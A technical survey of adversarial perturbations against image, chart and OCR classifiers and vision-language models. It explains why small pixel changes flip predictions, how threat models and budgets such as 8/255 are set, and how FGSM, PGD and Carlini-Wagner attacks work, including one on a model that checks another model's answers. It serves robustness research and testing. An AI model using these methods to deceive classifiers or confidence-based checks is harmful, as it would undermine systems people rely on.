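# Adversarial Perturbations to Chart and Image Classifiers

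## How a small pixel change can flip a classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In the standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reuses, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Researchers first described the effect in deep networks in 2013 and have since found it in essentially every kind of network. It matters to anyone who relies on software to sort photographs, charts or scanned documents, because high accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to accuracy on deliberately altered ones.

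### Images, scores and gradients

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. With 8 bits per pixel, the values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and software usually divides them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The smallest change in brightness is then 1/255, or about 0.004. A colour image has three such grids. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. Each colour photograph in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, has 3,072, and a colour input of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for larger networks, has 150,528. An image's numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a perturbation moves that point a short distance.

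A classifier assigns a label to each such point. It computes a number called a logit for each class and picks the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With two classes, a single score s is enough. It is positive for one class and negative for the other, and 1/(1 + e^−s) gives the probability of the positive class. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the other classes. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two leading classes tie, and an image with a negative margin lies on the wrong side of it.

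Training a classifier requires a measure of how wrong its answer is, called the loss. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it is about 0.2 when that probability is 0.82 and about 1.3 when it is 0.26. During training, software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The same calculation also gives a gradient with respect to the input, which is how fast the loss would rise if each pixel got slightly brighter. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this second gradient to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

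A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. An image encoder turns the pixels into lists of numbers, which a language model processes alongside the words. The language model produces the answer one word-piece at a time, with a set of logits over the whole vocabulary for each, so the gradient of the answer with respect to every pixel can still be computed.

### The discovery

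Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation r that would make a network give the image x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss measured against the wrong label, adjusting the weighting until the label flipped with as little change as possible. This worked on every sample they tried. With AlexNet, then the best-known image network, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that the network labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

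General sensitivity to noise does not explain these errors, because much larger random perturbations caused fewer of them. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 percent. Chosen perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Some of the perturbations also fooled a network they were not designed for. The team split the MNIST training set in half, trained a network on each half, and tested the second network on images perturbed to fool the first. It misclassified 5.9 percent of them, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise of the same size. When the team scaled the perturbations up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate was 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for noise of that size.

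Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples fill low-probability "pockets" scattered through image space like the rational numbers among the reals, always close by but almost never hit by chance. They also checked whether anything in AlexNet's architecture would prevent the effect, by computing an upper bound on how much each layer can stretch a small difference in its input. The bounds for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. Bounds this large leave adversarial examples possible without proving that they exist, whereas a small enough product would have ruled them out.

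Biggio, Corona and colleagues reached the same idea from computer security, where spammers and malware writers had been adapting to filters for years. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), describes an attack that uses the gradient of the classifier's score to lower that score, with a cap on the total change to the input. They made a linear classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7 with a cap of 5,000 brightness steps over the whole image, an average of about six per pixel.

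Biggio and colleagues tested their attack mainly on malicious PDF files. The classifiers counted how often around 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove them without breaking the file, so the attack was only allowed to raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but mainly because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, which left the attack without a gradient to follow. When they added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, it succeeded far more often. Later defences were also mistaken for robust because they lacked a useful gradient.

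### The linear explanation

The pocket explanation did not last long. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) recounts later work which found that adversarial examples form dense regions rather than isolated points. By then, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had offered a much simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear model multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker changes each of n pixels by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the score, and the total shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

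Suppose a linear model sorts greyscale charts of 256 by 256 pixels into "rising" (positive score) and "falling" (negative score). It has 65,536 weights, each of size 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. Changing every pixel by one brightness step in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by

65,536 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 2.57.

If each pixel instead goes up or down by one step at random, with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the score moves by only about √65,536 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 0.01 (one standard deviation). The ratio between the two shifts is 256, the square root of the pixel count.

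A chart with a score of +1.5 has a predicted probability of 0.82 for "rising". If an attacker moves every pixel one brightness step against the sign of its weight, the score falls to −1.07 and the probability to 0.26, so the label flips. The score crosses zero once about 58 percent of the pixels have moved. Random noise would need an amplitude of roughly 150 brightness steps for a typical draw to shift the score by 1.5, and half the draws would raise the score instead of lowering it.

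The sum does not account for a limit that matters for charts in particular, which is that white background pixels cannot get any brighter. On a chart that is almost entirely white, the attacker can use only the pixels that need darkening, about half of them, so one step moves the score by about 1.29 and does not change the label. Two steps are enough to flip it and are still very hard to see.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this effect with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the input gradient. For a logistic regression model, which is linear, moving each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate in telling MNIST 3s from 7s from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible, but MNIST digits are close to pure black and white and a person can still read them. On a photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel was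 enough to change the label from GoogLeNet, a large network of the time. That change is equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's own conversion.

The linear account also suggests why perturbations carry over between models. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one will usually fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a shallow linear classifier images that had fooled a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points and is much less linear, agreed with the deep network 54.3 percent of the time when both were wrong.

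### Are deep networks linear enough?

The linear explanation requires deep networks to be roughly linear near an image, although they are not linear overall. Many networks consist of units that pass positive values and output zero for negative ones. Such a network divides image space into regions and is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and located every point where the line passes from one region to the next. On a strict reading of the linear explanation, both ends should lie in the same region. They did not, and the gradient-sign direction crossed significantly more regions than a random direction did, so the paper calls the linearity assumption falsified.

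That verdict seems a little strong. A function made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight overall, so small changes add up much as they would along a line. A stronger objection, from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), is that attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step do better than attacks that take a single large one. On a linear function the gradient is the same everywhere, so recomputing it would not help.

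The shift ε × m × n grows with the number of pixels only if the weights do not shrink. If the chart's resolution doubles in each dimension, it has four times as many pixels, and a model can give exactly the same score with weights a quarter of the size. One brightness step per pixel then still moves the score by 2.57. Linearity therefore explains how tiny changes can add up, but not why images lie so close to a trained network's decision boundary. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue that the boundary tilts towards the data along directions in which real images hardly vary, so a short step in such a direction is enough to cross it.

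### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorists have gone further and argued that no classifier could escape. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to every region of substantial size, a property called concentration of measure. One theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, concerns a class whose region fills less than half of the cube of all possible images. It states that an image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

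1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and U is the class's highest density in the cube.

In the chart example, changing all 65,536 pixels by one brightness step moves the image a distance of 256/255, almost exactly 1. If images of the class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and an attack of that length could succeed on at least 99.3 percent of them, whatever the classifier. But a randomly chosen point of the cube looks like television static. Real charts and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, where their density is enormous. If the volume a class occupies shrinks by even a tenth of a percent per dimension, U exceeds 10^28 and the lower bound on the probability falls below zero, so it no longer guarantees anything.

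Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this on real images. They downsampled high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same, and attacked a range of architectures at each size. As resolution rose, the share of the space that each class occupied shrank exponentially, which undermines the assumptions of most of the inevitability theorems. Yet the distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily, so adversarial examples became easier to find. Dimension clearly matters, but the best-known proofs of why do not apply to real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

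Salvatore and colleagues applied the geometric argument to the network instead of the data. They considered the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence, and estimated its dimension by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reached that confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. Natural photographs of a single class had about 10 by the same measure. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the set for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" had over 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, and so did the set for a string of gibberish. If the set for "cat" fills nearly the whole space, a small change to any picture of a dog can produce an input that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

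Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, down to about 250 dimensions. Some of the sampled images looked like their intended class, but only in the lowest-dimensional cases.

This describes the problem vividly, but it is hard to accept as a cause. The samples begin as random noise, which fills every dimension. If a network is easy to fool, each sample needs to move only a little, so the finished collection is still mostly noise and still has a high dimension. The measured dimension therefore partly measures vulnerability, and the method itself produces some correlation between the two. The finding about what the sampled images look like does not depend on the dimension estimate and is harder to dismiss.

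### Predictive patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed these flips to the training data. They call a pattern in the pixels a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label, and a robust one if the correlation survives the worst small perturbation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness. If images contain faint patterns that predict the label well, a network will learn them even if a small perturbation can reverse them. An attacker can then alter those patterns without changing anything a person would notice.

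"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which each CIFAR-10 training image was perturbed slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, and was then relabelled with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained from scratch on these images scored 63.3 percent on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, where guessing would score 10 percent. In a harsher version, every image of a given class was perturbed toward the same wrong class and relabelled to match, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7 percent. The perturbations therefore contained information that helps identify real images of each class, and were not just meaningless quirks of the first network.

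Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0 and 33.4 percent, so the core result holds. A companion experiment held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues had also tried to remove the fragile features from a training set, and reported that ordinary training on the filtered images gave a fairly robust network. In the replication, such a network kept 42.2 percent accuracy under changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, but only 2.0 percent at 8/255, where a network trained directly on adversarial examples kept 61.6 percent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues instead attribute the gap to incomplete filtering, because they found that the network trained on the filtered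 images still used fragile features.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that fragile features might not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed some that fooled one network but from which a new network learned nothing. Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs" and measured how common they are. They tested every successful attack on four more networks, identical to the first except for their random starting weights. They attributed the attack to a shared feature if the four networks' average output changed about as much as it does between real images of the two classes, and to a quirk of the first network's weights if it hardly changed.

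A very small perturbation often exposes flaws specific to one model, while a larger one is more likely to expose something that similar models share. At 1/255 per pixel, 51 percent of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network had almost no effect on the four other networks (a change below 5 percent of the normal difference between classes). The share fell to 32 percent at 3/255, 10 percent at 5/255 and 0.1 percent at 8/255. Attacks that exploit one model's flaws are also easily undone. When the team deliberately built attacks that would not carry over to other networks and then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training, 86 percent of the images went back to their original label, whereas ordinary attacks kept the false label 95 percent of the time.

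Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside networks, offers another possible explanation. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere slightly with each other. This is harmless on normal inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up on a chosen target. Small effects add up in the same way as in the chart example, with features in place of pixels. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more overlap were mostly easier to attack, and training them on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. The theory would also explain the relabelling experiment, since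 the perturbations would carry traces of useful features.

The evidence from real networks is more limited. In ResNet18, an image network of moderate size, images altered by a strong iterative attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last block of layers as clean images did, while a single-step attack barely changed the number there. The activations of robust versions of the network were also easier to break down into separate features, which Gorton and Lewis take as an indirect sign of less overlap. They could not directly vary superposition in a network of that size, so it remains unknown how much of its vulnerability comes from overlap.

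## Fixing the terms of a test: access, aim and size of change

A claim that an attack fools a classifier 90 percent of the time means little unless it specifies what the attacker knew, which errors counted and how far the image could change. Security researchers call these conditions a threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a limit on how far the image could change, no defence could pass, because an attacker could replace the whole picture. Readers also cannot directly compare success rates obtained under different threat models, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out.

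### Access and queries

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient for every pixel. One who sees only scores can try a change and check whether the margin shrinks, while one who sees only the final answer learns nothing until that answer flips. An attacker with no access has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope it also works on the target. The final answer can be recognised text instead of a class, as in the label-only attacks that Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, ran on text-recognition software to make assignment sheets harder to copy into a chatbot.

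Tests of defences usually give the attacker full, or white-box, access to the model. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but a model that withstands those attackers may still fail against a white-box attack. Restricted access makes more sense for measuring how exposed a particular service is to outsiders.

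The attacker's level of access can decide the result. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked a model that checked another model's answers. The checker held up when the attacker had no access to it, did worse when the attacker could query it, and collapsed when the attacker had its gradients.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) also includes the number of queries in the attacker's capabilities. An attack that fails after 100 queries may succeed after 10,000, so the tester should set the limit before the test. A realistic limit depends on what the service charges and how many near-identical images it accepts from one account.

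### Which errors count

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose in advance. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the first requires C(x′) ≠ y and the second C(x′) = y*, where C(x′) is the model's answer to the altered image, y the correct label and y* the attacker's choice. The two aims are the same when there are only two classes, but with more classes the targeted attack is harder.

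Untargeted attacks suit a test of worst-case accuracy. A targeted test is more informative when an attacker would benefit from one particular error. For example, someone hiding malware needs the filter to classify a malicious file as harmless and gains nothing if it classifies a harmless file as malicious. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) describes attacks on text recognition that replaced chosen words with their antonyms, which does more damage to a contract than a random misspelling.

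Many systems accept a model's answer only if its confidence is high enough, so an attack can succeed by changing the confidence alone. Khanmohammadi and colleagues perturbed images to do this while keeping the answer identical to the last character. They had set one confidence filter to accept 10 percent of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8 percent of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

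### Where the change enters

An attacker who can edit the image file controls every pixel exactly. If the system takes screenshots, the browser draws the page first, and scaling or font smoothing may alter the perturbation. A camera adds blur and changes the lighting and angle. In the 2018 text-recognition experiments, Tesseract, the text reader under attack, generally rejected images as too noisy when the perturbations were large enough to work on physical documents. The point of entry also affects how much change a person would tolerate. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) treats changes up to 8/255 as unnoticeable in a digital ballot image but allows 16/255 for physical ballots.

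An attacker may be able to change the data behind a chart and let the charting software draw it. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes attacks on 30-day windows of market data, with changes sized to typical daily volatility. For these attacks, the limit on the size of change has to apply to the prices instead of the pixels. Moving one price slightly can shift part of a black line onto white background, which changes some pixels by the full brightness range even though the chart looks ordinary.

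### Three ways to measure size

The size of a change to pixels is usually measured with a norm. Suppose an attack changes a four-pixel greyscale image by +3, −4, 0 and 0 brightness levels.

- The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, so it is 2.
- The L2 norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5 levels, or 0.020 on the 0-to-1 scale.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 4 levels, or 0.016.

An L-infinity budget permits a faint change everywhere, while an L0 budget permits a few specks of any colour. An L2 budget lets the attacker spread the change out or concentrate it. With the common L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, the attacker could change all of the image's 3,072 numbers by 2.3 levels each, or a single number by 127 levels.

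L2 budgets are not comparable between image sizes. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 budget of 0.5 changes each colour value by only about a third of a level on the 0–255 scale. An L-infinity budget sets the same limit on each pixel at any image size, although a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change.

### The 8/255 convention

The most common L-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to eight levels, about 3 percent of the range. A mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, and white can darken to 247. The change usually looks like a faint coloured grain. Printed figures often exaggerate it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026), for example, shows the difference between clean and attacked images amplified 50 times.

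Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this budget for CIFAR-10. They wanted the permitted changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images" and called for better measures of it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made the same budget the standard for their public ranking of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, and chose 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They took their limits from earlier literature, reasoning that an image's true label should stay the same within them. This is a weaker requirement than making the changes invisible.

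Against undefended models, 8/255 is far more than an attacker needs. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 91.7 percent on clean images to 39.2 percent at 1/255, 6.5 percent at 2/255 and almost zero at 4/255. On larger photographs of birds, a budget of 1/255 cut another network's accuracy from 73.7 percent to 0.15 percent. A test at 8/255 alone would give both networks the same score of zero. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against its budget, up to the point where the attack always succeeds.

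### What people can see

A norm treats every pixel alike, which human vision does not. SSIM and LPIPS are meant to match human vision more closely. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS feeds both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart its internal activations are, so identical images score 0. In *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, average SSIM was 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, while average LPIPS was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at the same sizes. *RAID* warns that a good score shows low distortion but does not prove that people cannot see the change.

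Testing whether people notice a perturbation takes an experiment with people. Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 participants online and showed each of them 50 images, which were ten bird photographs in five versions from clean to 8/255. After seeing clean and altered examples, the participants judged whether each image was altered. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to identify the altered image in pairs of face photographs, with 30 pairs per perturbation budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten groups of participants sorted 50 images, half of them altered, into clean and perturbed.

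| Altered images that people identified | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka (birds) | most | over 80% | not tested |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (faces, in pairs) | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | not tested | 27% | 42% |

Detection rates for changes of 8/255 range from 27 to over 80 percent. Some of the gap probably comes from the task, since the bird study gave people several versions of the same photograph to compare. Detection rates are also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because someone who calls every image altered would score 100 percent. The attack method also matters. In a second experiment for the 2026 paper, ten people saw 40 images altered by four methods, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked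 most altered. They picked 84 percent of the images made by one method and about 30 percent of those made by two others. Staying within 8/255 is therefore poor evidence that a change is imperceptible, and anyone making that claim would need to test it on their own images.

A perturbation can also influence people who take it for noise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, which was enough to notice. People made more mistakes on these images than on controls with the same perturbation flipped upside down, so loss of image quality alone does not explain the errors. Without a time limit, people generally still recognised the objects.

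Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used budgets of 2 to 16 levels, with about 390 people in each main experiment. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, perturbed towards different classes, and answered questions such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. At two levels, they agreed with the perturbation 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. A neural network that the perturbations were not designed for agreed 85.3 percent of the time. The human effect is real but tiny. Earlier experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was close to chance once controls were in place.

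There is some evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a picture appears to show. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that perturbations which fooled an unusually robust model "not infrequently" had a similar effect on human viewers. In such cases the model's new answer is arguably not a mistake. The observation comes from inspecting examples, not from a controlled study.

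### Noise on a blank background

Texture hides noise. *GreedyFool* (2020) demonstrates this with small patches altered by 100 levels, which are obvious on a smooth area and hard to find on a textured one. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) uses a formula for the smallest visible change at each pixel:

threshold = T + B − 0.3 × min(T, B),

where T measures the surrounding texture and B the effect of local brightness. On a blank background T is zero and only B is left.

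SSIM behaves in a similar way. Its contrast and pattern term for one window is

(2 × covariance + 58.5) / (variance before + variance after + 58.5),

with brightness on the 0-to-255 scale. Take a textured patch with a standard deviation of 40 levels and add random noise of plus or minus 8. The variance rises from 1,600 to 1,664, the covariance stays at about 1,600, and the score is 0.98. On a pure white patch, half the pixels cannot get brighter and the rest darken by 8, which gives a variance of 16 and a score of 0.79. On a light grey patch the noise can go both ways, and the score drops to 0.48.

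Work on documents suggests the same. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) identifies the clean white page as a particular obstacle for attackers and hides the changes in a fake watermark. *FAWA* (2020) takes the same approach and found that replacing letters required 72 percent less perturbation on a grey background than on a white one. A white page can therefore force an attacker to make larger changes and make those changes harder to hide. But a bright page may also conceal some of the noise, since Elsayed and colleagues note that small changes can be more noticeable in dark regions.

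Nobody seems to have directly measured how visible adversarial noise is on charts. In the closest study, *CHAOS* (2025), Moured, Chen and colleagues showed 42 people charts with blur, speckle and other ordinary damage. They set their "easy" level at the strongest damage under which at least 90 percent of participants could still read the chart and answer a question about it. People can read a chart through noise they clearly see, so these levels are weak evidence of whether noise would go unnoticed.

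### What survives saving

An attack usually computes with fractional brightness levels, which an 8-bit image file cannot store. If an attack changes a pixel from 200 to 200.4, saving the image rounds it back to 200, but a change to 200.6 is rounded up to 201. Some software drops the fraction instead of rounding, so 200.9 becomes 200 and 199.9 becomes 199.

Correctly rounding pixel values to whole levels removes any perturbation with an L-infinity budget below half a level, whatever its success rate was before saving. Some published work, including a study of gold-price charts, uses budgets below one level. The panda perturbation from the standard illustration is also smaller than one level, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, so an 8-bit PNG file cannot store it exactly. Rounding can also push a perturbation over its budget. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, and a pixel change of that size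 may round up to 8.

The remedy is to save the image, reload it, then check both the budget and the model's answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this for every image in their 8/255 tests. The file should be in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression changes pixels much more than rounding does, and some defences rely on it.

### Counting the successes

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 80.

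- Clean accuracy is 80/100 = 80 percent.
- Robust accuracy is 20/100 = 20 percent.
- The attack success rate is 60/80 = 75 percent.

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, which here is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. If the tester also counts the 20 images that the model already misclassified, the success rate rises to 80 percent. An attack that did nothing would score 20 percent by that method. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly, so a reader has to check. In a targeted test, the tester should also leave out images that already receive the target answer.

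If the tester runs several attacks, an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. Suppose the classifier labels 80 of 100 unaltered images correctly. One attack flips 50 of those 80, another flips 45, and between them they flip 60. Robust accuracy is then 20 percent, whereas the first attack alone would give 30 percent. The 20 percent is still an upper bound, because a stronger attack might flip more.

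Counting a model's existing errors as successful attacks can reverse a comparison between models. Redgrave and Czajka trained one bird classifier with standard adversarial training and another with their own variant. With perturbations of size 1/255, accuracy fell from 34.6 to 27.8 percent for the first and from 57.2 to 44.0 percent for the second. If every wrong answer counts as a success, the attack's success rate is 72 percent against the first model and 56 percent against the second, which makes the first look much easier to fool. Among images that each model had classified correctly before the attack, the attack caused errors on 20 percent for the first and 23 percent for the second. The second model still gives more correct answers under attack because its initial accuracy was much higher.

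## Testing with full access to the model

A tester who has a model's weights should first try attacks that use them, because full access also permits any attack an outsider could run. A well-run white-box test should therefore succeed on every image where a weaker attack succeeds. But white-box tests often go wrong without an error message, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

### One step along the gradient

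The fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L),

where x is the clean image, ε the budget and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so almost every pixel moves by the full budget. The tester then clips the result to the valid range, 0 to 1. A targeted version computes the loss against the wanted label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

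The method needs only one gradient computation. For a two-class linear model like the chart example, it gives the most damaging perturbation the L-infinity budget allows. It also works well on undefended deep networks. Mądry and colleagues used it with a budget of 0.3 to cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 percent. But on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks, it reduced accuracy only to 56.1 percent with a budget of 8/255, while a 20-step attack with the same budget reduced it to 45.8 percent. Carlini and colleagues advise against using the one-step method as the only test because its inventors never meant it as a strong attack.

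### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step and recomputes the gradient each time:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α × sign(∇L at x(t)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces the image with the nearest one the budget allows. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each pixel separately.

Suppose the budget is 4/255, the step is 3/255 and a pixel starts at brightness 128. If the gradient is positive twice in a row, the pixel goes to 131 and then to 134. That is 6 levels above its original value, so the projection cuts it back to 132. A pixel that starts at 253 is also limited by the maximum brightness of 255. The first step takes it to 256, which is within the budget but above the maximum, so it is cut to 255. The second step takes it to 258, which is cut to 257 to stay within the budget and then to 255 to stay within the valid range.

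An L2 budget applies to the whole image, so the projection shrinks all the changes by the same factor. A perturbation of +3, −4, 0 and 0 levels has an L2 norm of 5, and a budget of 2.5 would halve it to +1.5, −2, 0 and 0.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the perturbation budget instead of from the clean image, because different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

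Restarting the attack lowered the accuracy of an MNIST network trained to resist attacks. Accuracy was 93.2 percent after one run of 40 steps, 90.4 percent after 20 such runs, and 89.3 percent after 20 runs of 100 steps.

### When cross-entropy stalls

The loss in these formulas is usually cross-entropy, the same loss used in training. Its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, and numerical rounding can make it exactly zero.

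Scaling up the weights of the linear chart classifier can make PGD fail. Each weight has size 0.01, and a chart with a score of 1.5 has a probability of 0.82 for "rising". The cross-entropy gradient for each pixel has size (1 − 0.82) × 0.01 = 0.0018, which is large enough for PGD to use. Suppose the developer multiplies every weight, and any constant term, by 100. The score becomes 150, but every image keeps its old label, and changing each pixel by one brightness step still flips this chart's label. The probability of "falling" is now e^−150, or about 10^−65. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer stores zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point and the test reports that the model is robust.

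A margin loss, which is the margin with its sign reversed, avoids this. In the rescaled chart model, its gradient has size 1 at every pixel and points in the same direction as before.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made this loss popular, although their own attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. For a perturbation δ and a target class t, it minimises

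‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( largest other logit − logit of t, −κ ).

The first term is the squared L2 norm. The second falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0 any lead is enough, and a larger κ requires a wider lead, which makes the misclassification more confident. A binary search finds a small c that still produces the target label. To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimises w. It then rounds the pixels to whole brightness levels. If the rounded image no longer gets the target label, a search that changes one pixel value at a time can restore it.

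Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of the objective function f on MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes. The logit margin succeeded on every image, while the same formula applied to probabilities succeeded on only 44 percent. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but its perturbations were about 25 percent larger than the logit margin's.

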